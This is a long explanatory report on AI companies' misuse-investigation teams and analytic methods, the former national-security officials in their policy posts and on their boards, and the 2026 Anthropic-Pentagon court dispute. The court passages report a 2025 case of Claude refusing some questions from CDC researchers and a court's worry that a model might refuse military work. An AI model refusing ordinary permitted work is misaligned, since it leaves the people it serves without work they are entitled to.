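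OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, observed that the two accounts agree on the main fact that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin also admits that TNW, which ran the article, should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

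The disagreement is therefore largely about whether several specialists who report to the same executive are a team. Dividing the work by subject makes some sense, because a trial in which beginners work with bacteria has almost nothing in common with a hacking test. A biologist who runs the biological work also does not have to persuade a generalist that mass spectrometry matters.

The risk lies in decisions that cross subjects. Someone has to make sure that "High" means a comparable danger in biology and in cybersecurity, and to notice when two abilities that look tolerable separately are dangerous together. A dedicated team could do this full time, but Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Specialists who disagree with the people who want to release a model now have to argue their case from inside teams whose other members may have different priorities. How much this matters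 will depend on whether Jain backs the specialists.

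## Intelligence analysts in the teams that track misuse

Misuse investigators look for dangerous users, whereas weapons specialists estimate what a model could do for such a user. Of the jobs at an AI company, the investigators' work is the closest to an intelligence analyst's. Psychologists have tested some of the methods that analysts use, so there is evidence about the skill as well as the people.

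### The teams and their staff

The best-known member of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team is Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator. According to OpenAI, Nimmo co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He then became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, and later led threat intelligence at Meta. He made his name by exposing covert campaigns, largely from publicly available material, and his career shows that a person can learn this work without working for a government. By October 2025, Nimmo and his co-authors had counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

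Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team is part of its Safeguards organisation. *Threat Intelligence* divides the team's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the user did and, if the evidence allows, work out who the user is. Anthropic bans the accounts, improves its safeguards and sometimes shares its findings with governments or other companies. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and investigators found others.

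Neither company seems to publish how many of its investigators once worked for an intelligence agency or the armed forces. Anthropic's job notice for the weapons-misuse manager shows that the company values such experience but does not require it. Pruet, who once headed an intelligence branch, joined a different team and wrote about policy.

### From a refused request to a public report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one investigation in enough detail for an outsider to follow most of it. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister that month. The plan included fake accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to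 polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without its help.

OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention to the account. It could have been an automated alarm, the refused request or a tip from outside.

The progress report named a hashtag, roughly "right-wing symbiont", that the operators claimed to have launched. The investigators searched for it and found small numbers of posts on several sites from late October, alongside cartoons on the themes in the user's plan. Many of the accounts were only days old. In November the same cartoons appeared with a more idiomatic version of the hashtag, presumably because the operators had corrected their Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video.

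Older activity also matched the user's descriptions. One X account that used the hashtag in November had previously posted only for a few days in January, when it insulted a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group. The user had described attacks on both. Another of the user's documents named a website that published dissidents' personal details. The name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 and linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

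OpenAI banned the account and linked it to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". It did not say how confident it was in this attribution or how it had ruled out alternatives. It was more careful about the scale of the operation, writing that it could not prove or disprove all the claims in the user's documents, which referred to 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere.

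Outsiders can check the hashtags, cartoons and dates if the platforms have not deleted them. They cannot see the user's prompts or account details, so they have to trust OpenAI's link between the public posts and its customer. No one can check some of the most serious claims, such as the user's statement that Chinese operators had disguised themselves as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

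The campaign against Takaichi seems to have had little effect. In late November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. According to the user, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms in its wider work, and fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3 per cent) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

The user kept sharing information with ChatGPT after the refusal, and the later documents were the best evidence. An intelligence agency might have left the account open to learn more. A company has much less excuse for serving a customer it knows is harassing dissidents, but once it bans the account, it can no longer see what that customer does next.

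### How analysts weigh evidence

Analysts learn to separate observations from conclusions. In the Takaichi case, investigators observed that a user named a hashtag and that the hashtag appeared online. They concluded that the user worked with the people who had posted it. OpenAI mostly keeps the two separate, using phrases such as "according to the user".

Analysts are also supposed to say how sure they are, in words that mean the same to the reader as to the writer. In 1961 American officers thought the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. American intelligence agencies now have a written scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. They rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence.

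OpenAI's investigators use similar words, though it is unclear whether they follow the same scale. They judged that a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men "very likely" came from Cambodia. Part of the evidence was that a few of the users had told ChatGPT they worked in Cambodian scams, including in requests for tax advice that gave the user's occupation as "scammer".

#### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. The analyst judges the explanation with the least evidence against it to be the most likely, even if more evidence supports another.

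In the Takaichi case, the user might have been an officer reporting honestly, a contractor exaggerating results to please a client, or someone making the whole thing up. The website hardly helps to tell these apart, because OpenAI had exposed it more than a year earlier and anyone could have read about it. The hashtag helps much more, because it was new and very few people had seen it, so someone with no connection to the campaign would have been unlikely to know it. But it doesn't help to tell an honest officer from an exaggerating contractor, since both would have known it.

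#### Moving from 20 to 50 per cent

Evidence should change an analyst's mind according to how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that investigators have 1,000 suspicious accounts and know from earlier cases that about 200 of them will belong to a state-run network. They then notice a pattern of activity that 80 per cent of network accounts show, but only 20 per cent of the others:

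- network accounts with the pattern: 80 per cent of 200 = 160
- other accounts with the pattern: 20 per cent of 800 = 160

Half of the accounts with the pattern therefore belong to the network. The pattern was four times as likely in a network account as in any other, which raised the probability from 20 to 50 per cent. The calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 4 and become even when multiplied by four. An analyst who forgot how rare network accounts were might have said 80 per cent.

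A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 80 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Clues about online accounts often overlap. In another case, OpenAI judged that some accounts likely came from mainland China, partly because the users wrote in the simplified characters common there and were active during Chinese business hours. People who write in simplified characters usually also keep those hours, so the second clue adds less than an independent one would. Neither clue helps much in judging whether the users worked for the state, because millions of ordinary office workers in China do both.

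#### Indicators that wear out

To get early warning of a threat, analysts list the signs they would expect to see if it were growing, called indicators, and watch for them. These indicators can stop working. A sophisticated hacking campaign used to suggest a government or a large criminal group, because few others had the skilled staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who was behind an operation, because AI had let single operators attack many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

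In the example above, this is like a clue that used to be four times as likely under one explanation and is now equally likely under both, so it no longer changes the 20 per cent probability. Anthropic's study of its 832 banned accounts suggested a replacement. The most dangerous users now stood out by how well they got AI to coordinate the parts of an attack, rather than by technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for this, but the new indicator will presumably lose its value too.

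### Do the methods work?

Intelligence agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their own forecasts. One Canadian government unit kept enough records for outsiders to do so, and *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines about six years of its reports. Fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa had given numerical probabilities for their forecasts, but only in internal versions that their readers never saw. Two experts from outside the division then judged whether the forecasts had come true.

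In 94 per cent of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, the analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50 per cent. Someone who always gave the more common answer would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. The analysts were also too cautious, especially on important questions. When Mandel and Barnes made the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90, the typical gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They fitted and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advised other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

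The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether they had come true. Including them made the overall score only slightly worse. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined another 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found that analysts were accurate but underconfident.

These results reflect well on the analysts, but without a comparison group they can't show which habits made the forecasts good. Forecasting also differs from investigating misuse, because an election forecast can be checked against the result, while investigators at an AI company may never learn whether they identified the right culprit. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to hear from Beijing whether its user was a police officer.

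#### A test of ACH

ACH has fared worse. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 British analysts into two groups. One group learned ACH in half a day and had to use it, while the other could use any approach and learned ACH only afterwards. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the captive, such as the languages he spoke. The correct answer had a probability of 46 per cent.

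| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the answer | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. ACH made analysts think harder about the evidence and their assumptions but did not make them noticeably more accurate, perhaps partly because it has no step for taking account of the population shares, which correspond to the 20 per cent in the earlier example. Most of those trained in ACH also ignored its central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each tribe, and counted the evidence for it too. This was sensible because the rule discards useful information.

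The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users also had to list signs to watch for in future. Of the 68 signs they listed, 27 could have pointed either way.

The experiment gave participants the four possible answers, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Prompting such explanations may be its main value in a case like the campaign against Takaichi, where investigators have to come up with the possibilities themselves. Dhami and colleagues expected ACH to do no better on real problems, which are messier, but this remains to be tested.

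Confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to cure, may also be less common than ACH's supporters assume. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets. About 66 per cent weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. In a separate experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, 62 per cent of those who saw an ACH-style table relied on supporting evidence alone. When the researchers turned the table on its side, so that each explanation had its own row, the figure was 39 per cent. Turning the table is an easy improvement if the result holds up, but the result comes from a single task.

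#### Training in probability

Short lessons in probability have better support. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 Canadian trainees to turn percentages into numbers of cases, as in the example with 160 accounts on each side. Excluding three people who had mostly answered fifty-fifty, 54 per cent of trainees began with probabilities for two opposite answers that added up to 100 per cent on all eight problems, and 83 per cent did so immediately after the lesson. Their answers also moved closer to the correct ones. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

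*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports a stronger test, from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than a control group. The gain is modest, but very few techniques in this field have shown any gain against a control group.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should stop assuming an imperfect technique is better than none. AI companies should be just as careful about adopting analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) merely because former analysts know it. Better evidence supports two other practices, starting from how common an activity is and giving a numerical probability for each conclusion, which investigators can later check against what happened. A company could teach its existing investigators both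 in an afternoon. To score them, it would then need cases with known answers, which it could perhaps create by having colleagues run simulated misuse campaigns on its service.

### What a company can and cannot see

A company's investigators can search its own records, so they can make comparisons that outsiders could not. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, one prompt to ChatGPT produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. Because both came from the same prompt, OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the accounts' follower counts, which were over 600,000 and 827 respectively.

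But the company can no longer observe a campaign once it moves elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that such activity is seldom confined to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. The posts against Takaichi did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's documents described experiments with Chinese models on local computers, which no American company can monitor. In the scam cases, OpenAI's main evidence of the victims' losses was what the scammers wrote. It could not verify their figures, which workers who report to a boss have a reason to inflate.

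Even on the company's own service, the account holder may not be the person misusing it. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole the digital keys that businesses use to access AI models and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who checked only the account name would have blamed the business whose key was stolen.

Investigators also know only about the people they catch. Scripps News reported that in October 2025 Nimmo told reporters AI misuse was still "evolution, not revolution", though he added that evolution in AI moves fast. His judgement was reasonable for the cases OpenAI had found, but those cases leave out the most careful attackers and anyone who runs a model privately. Less than a year later, Anthropic described lone operators who did the work of whole teams. Both accounts may be right, because Anthropic's evidence came mainly from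 hacking, while Nimmo was also talking about scams and propaganda.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. One of Anthropic's cases concerned spies who attacked Ukrainian and other European governments, partly by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with" public reporting that linked the spies to Midnight Blizzard, a group the American and British governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That wording is weaker than it appears, because the same evidence can be consistent with several culprits. It would be more useful to know how unlikely the evidence would be if someone else were responsible.

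Intelligence analysts can help by being suspicious when reports agree. They know the problem of circular reporting, in which one organisation repeats another's claim and the repetition looks like confirmation. When two AI companies blame the same group, their agreement is much stronger evidence if each reached that conclusion before reading the other's report.

### The privacy objection

Critics can object that misuse teams read users' conversations, and that former intelligence officers are especially poor candidates for the job. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and many would be upset to learn that a stranger had read the conversation. An intelligence agency generally needs legal authority to read an American's private messages, whereas a company can rely on its own terms of service. A former officer might also do an old colleague a favour, or look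 hardest at the nationalities their agency used to watch.

The companies say they read users' conversations only when they have a reason. Anthropic has told users that its employees cannot open conversations by default but may do so to enforce its rules. In 2024 it described a tool called Clio, which groups and summarises conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading each one. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of spam accounts whose conversations looked harmless individually. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect users planning to harm others, a small team of trained reviewers reads the conversations and may refer an imminent threat to the police.

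These limits protect most users, but they depend on accurate alarms. As with the nuclear classifier, most alarms may be false, so investigators who read only flagged conversations will still read many harmless ones. Neither company seems to publish how many conversations its investigators open, how many of those turn out to be harmless, or how often it gives material to a government without a legal order, though such figures would reveal little to an attacker.

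The specific complaint about intelligence careers has less evidence to support it. There seems to be no public case of a former officer at either company misusing a customer's conversations, although outsiders would probably not hear of one. Nimmo's record also counts against the fear of national bias. In November 2022, while he led threat intelligence at Meta, the company linked a covert network of accounts to people associated with the US military.

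A former journalist with the same access could do just as much damage. Users would be safer if the company logged every conversation that any investigator opened and had someone outside the team check the log. A government background matters more when an agency asks informally for help, since an investigator who hopes to return to government has a reason to agree. If the company had a written rule on when to insist on a court order, the investigator would not have to make that decision.

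## Former national-security officials in policy posts and on boards

Some former national-security officials hold senior roles at AI companies, where they advise executives, negotiate with governments or sit on boards. They include a general who headed the National Security Agency and two people who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration. Most have no formal say over whether a model is released, and for several it is hard to tell whether the job is safety, lobbying or sales.

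### Who holds which post

OpenAI has hired several former national-security officials as executives. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, was the Pentagon's acting policy chief under President Biden. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Dean Ball advised the White House science office on AI before leading OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, Ball described the job as shaping the company's policy on advanced AI and its internal governance. In November 2026, OpenAI added Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as a senior counselor.

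Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, has more power over releases than any of these executives. OpenAI (2024) put him on its board for his knowledge of cybersecurity, and he joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI later gave it the power to delay a release, and under the company's 2025 commitments to two state attorneys general, it can halt one. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. There seems to be no public record of the committee stopping a release.

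Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the same committee in September 2026. A machine-learning researcher, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later joined the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI but has promised to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. OpenAI gained a well-qualified overseer, but his promise prevents the government from using him for the testing he knows best.

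Anthropic has relied more on part-time advisers. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with 11 members. Jill Hruby ran the NNSA under President Biden and had earlier directed Sandia. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the NNSA in the first Trump administration. The others were:

- Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former senators from opposite parties
- Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense
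- David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA
- Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA
- Christopher Fonzone, formerly the top lawyer in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies
- Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, who had advised congressional leaders on national security
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank

Anthropic did not say whether it pays the council's members, and it gave the council no role in releasing models. Hodges and Kuiken were also serving on a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, a subject in which Anthropic has a commercial interest.

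Fontaine's position is unusual because he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

| Person | Government post | Company post | Formal say over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasha Baker | Acting under secretary of defense for policy | Head of national security policy, OpenAI | None known |
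| Dean Ball | Adviser in the White House science office | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | None known, but the job covers internal governance |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counselor, OpenAI | None known |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and Cyber Command | OpenAI Foundation board and safety committee | Can vote to delay or halt it |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at CAISI | OpenAI Foundation board and safety committee | Can vote to delay or halt it |
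| Jill Hruby | Head of the NNSA | Advisory council, Anthropic | None known |
| Richard Fontaine | White House, State Department and Pentagon advisory posts | Trustee and council member, Anthropic | Indirect, mainly through choosing board members |

### What they offer, and to which part of the business

Former officials know how the government buys things, which is a difficult process. Anthropic, for example, spent 18 months being vetted for a clearance to support Top Secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Former officials also know which information may go on which network, and what a commander or a cabinet secretary needs in a crisis, when there may be only minutes to decide and many reports are wrong. They also have contacts in government, who are likely to answer a call from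 someone like a former acting secretary of defense.

Personal access and knowledge of procurement mostly help AI companies win customers. Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government, once oversaw Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, and has worked for the defence companies Palantir and Anduril. ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board* reports that he has also joined the board of a company that helps other firms sell to the government. At Anthropic, Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, heads business with civilian federal agencies, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. These jobs are useful, but it would be hard to describe them as safety work.

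Anthropic's council is more about sales than its members' careers might suggest. The company asked it to help find high-impact uses of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and research, and to deepen partnerships with government. The company also mentioned industry standards for responsible use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way to secure a place in a lucrative market. That seems mostly right, since Anthropic already had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and was offering Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

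One way to classify these posts is by whether their holders can block a sale. Nakasone and Christiano can, since their committee may stop a product that customers are waiting for. Driscoll is supposed to help OpenAI's teams understand what national-security institutions need, which sounds more like product design. Baker, Ball and Zier are harder to classify, because the same policy chief title could cover persuading Congress to require tests, which is safety work, or to drop them, which is lobbying against it. The headline on Zier's profile credits her with leading OpenAI's limits on military AI, but the article does not show that she wrote them.

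### The dispute over military uses of Claude

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon severely tested this expertise. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

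In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The department replied that the law and the military chain of command determine how the country fights, and that no supplier should have a veto.

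Both positions are serious. The law limits what the military may do, but it offers little guidance on whether a particular model is good enough for a task, and Anthropic knew more about that than the Pentagon did. However, a supplier that can rule out a use because its product is unreliable could also rule it out because it dislikes the policy, and the customer can't easily tell which reason applies. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that this is too much uncertainty for the military to accept in a system that missions depend on.

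The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gives Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he will either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refuses.
- **27 February:** President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company.
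- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the under secretary who has been negotiating with Amodei, emails him that they are "very close" to a deal.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.
- **26 March:** The California court suspends the measures before it. On 8 April the Washington court declines to suspend the other designation.
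- **27 August:** The California court rules mostly for Anthropic.
- **25 September:** The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. The email of 4 March is even stranger, because Michael had described the company two days earlier as an "unacceptable national security threat".

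#### Why the courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin considered a law that lets the department exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage its systems. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that it could not, because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the department tests each new model before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the administration had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism of the administration.

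The appeals court in Washington considered a different law, passed in 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not question Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require one, and that a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

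The two courts also seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court accepted a refusal of this kind as evidence that Claude might fail the military. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

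The appeals court's worry is more plausible for future models than for those already installed, because Anthropic shapes a model's behaviour during training. The department's tests would probably catch an open refusal but might miss one that appears only in rare conditions. Customers don't see how other suppliers train their models either, so this is a better argument for thorough testing than for excluding one company.

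On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

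Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he meant the terms Anthropic had offered in the negotiations, the restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

#### What it did to work with other agencies

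Within days, agencies outside the military had also cut Anthropic off, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The NNSA, whose experts had helped to build Claude's nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Whether those orders covered the testing of nuclear safeguards is not public. If they did, a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons interrupted work that neither side objected to.

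Lin's order in March undid much of this. MeriTalk reported that by April Anthropic could not take Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies, and that military contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. Lin later ruled that eight civilian agencies, including the Department of Energy, had acted unlawfully by cutting off the company.

Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, Mythos, also made it awkward for the government to avoid the company. News outlets reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. By December, vetted security teams across the public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier trial had used Anthropic's models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four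 months. Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

The Pentagon, however, was moving its own classified work off Anthropic's models and hurrying to replace them with other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic had told the court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the restrictions took full effect. The restrictions did not take full effect, and in November investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public.

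### Whether former officials shaped the outcome

No public evidence shows that Anthropic's advisory council influenced the dispute. Lin's account of the negotiations names Amodei and Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, but no member of the council. Shanahan had held Hegseth's job in an acting capacity and might have been a useful intermediary. Either Anthropic did not ask him to help, or he tried and failed, or his role has not been made public.

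Former officials without company posts were more visible. Retired officers and former heads of the armed services filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, as did a group of former national-security officials. Ball signed another in March, before joining one of Anthropic's main competitors. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported a rehearing in October. These briefs made it harder to dismiss Anthropic's position as naive about war but did not persuade the majority.

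OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles under which its contracts don't allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. On paper, these are close to the two limits that Anthropic lost its contracts over. Baker and her colleagues may have known how to word limits so that the Pentagon could accept them. But OpenAI's wording may leave the military more room, and if Lin is right that the department was making an example of Anthropic, it would have been harder on Anthropic whatever the wording. Without the full contracts, an outsider can't say how much the former officials contributed.

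### The revolving-door objection

People call the movement of staff between government and the companies it deals with a revolving door. The worry about AI companies applies even if nobody is corrupt. A company that hires former defence officials gets persuasive people who know how to sell to the military, have spent their careers thinking about rival countries, and sincerely believe what those careers taught them. The contracts they win pay for more such hires and give the company a reason to keep the military happy. Limits on a model's use then become negotiable. Meanwhile, officials still in government can see where their predecessors went and may go easy on a possible employer.

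The companies' own statements partly support this. Anthropic said its council would help the United States and its close allies keep "enduring technological advantages". In the newsletter that introduced Achiam as chief futurist, Baker warned that governments that wait for certainty about AI may lose time to competitors who are learning by using it. She may well be right, but a company could use the same reasoning to justify releasing a model before finishing its tests.

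Defence contractors hire many former government officials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in 2021 that 14 large contractors had employed about 1,700 recently departed senior and procurement officials in 2019. In a 2008 report, GAO estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts connected with their old offices, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen. The law often permits such work, so these estimates are not proof of wrongdoing. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found in 2014 that companies' share prices tended to rise when they hired former Defense Department appointees, so investors evidently expected the hires to be profitable.

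The best evidence on whether investors are paying for skill or for access comes from lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. Their knowledge hadn't changed, so the lost income must mostly have been payment for access. AI companies may have drawn the same conclusion. Anthropic chose its council from both parties, and OpenAI employs officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, which protects the companies' access whoever wins an election.

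None of this research measures whether such hires make a company less careful, the most important question here. A 2017 study by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster comes closer, finding that financial firms took less risk after hiring former regulators. That finding may apply better to Christiano than to Driscoll, because a bank regulator's job is to limit risk, while an Army secretary's is largely to get equipment to soldiers.

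Anthropic's conduct is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It refused its largest military customer's central demand even though 11 former officials and public figures were advising it and up to $200 million was at stake. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because Anthropic had agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its other restrictions. Nobody outside the company knows whether its advisers encouraged that.

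#### The case for intermediaries

Defenders of these appointments reply that governments and AI companies otherwise misunderstand each other, sometimes dangerously. In the dispute, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. They presumably meant to be flexible, but Michael took it as a request for a place in the chain of command during a battle. Someone who had worked in a command centre could have warned them how the offer would sound.

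The department wrongly believed that Anthropic could remotely switch off Claude on a classified network. An official who had installed such a model could have quickly corrected this.

Anthropic, however, already had people who could have explained each side to the other. Advisory council members are of little use if nobody consults them at the right moment, and explanation doesn't help if one side mainly wants to punish the other. The argument for intermediaries is therefore stronger for routine work, such as agreeing how to test a model on a classified network, than for a political fight.

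### The ethics rules

American law restricts former officials' work for a new employer mostly by limiting their contact with the government. They may never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract or case in which they were personally and substantially involved. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. Since 2018, the most senior military officers and their civilian equivalents have had to wait two years before lobbying the Defense Department or helping behind the scenes with someone else's lobbying of it. An official who played a key part in awarding or managing a contract worth more than $10 million generally may not take pay from that contractor for a year.

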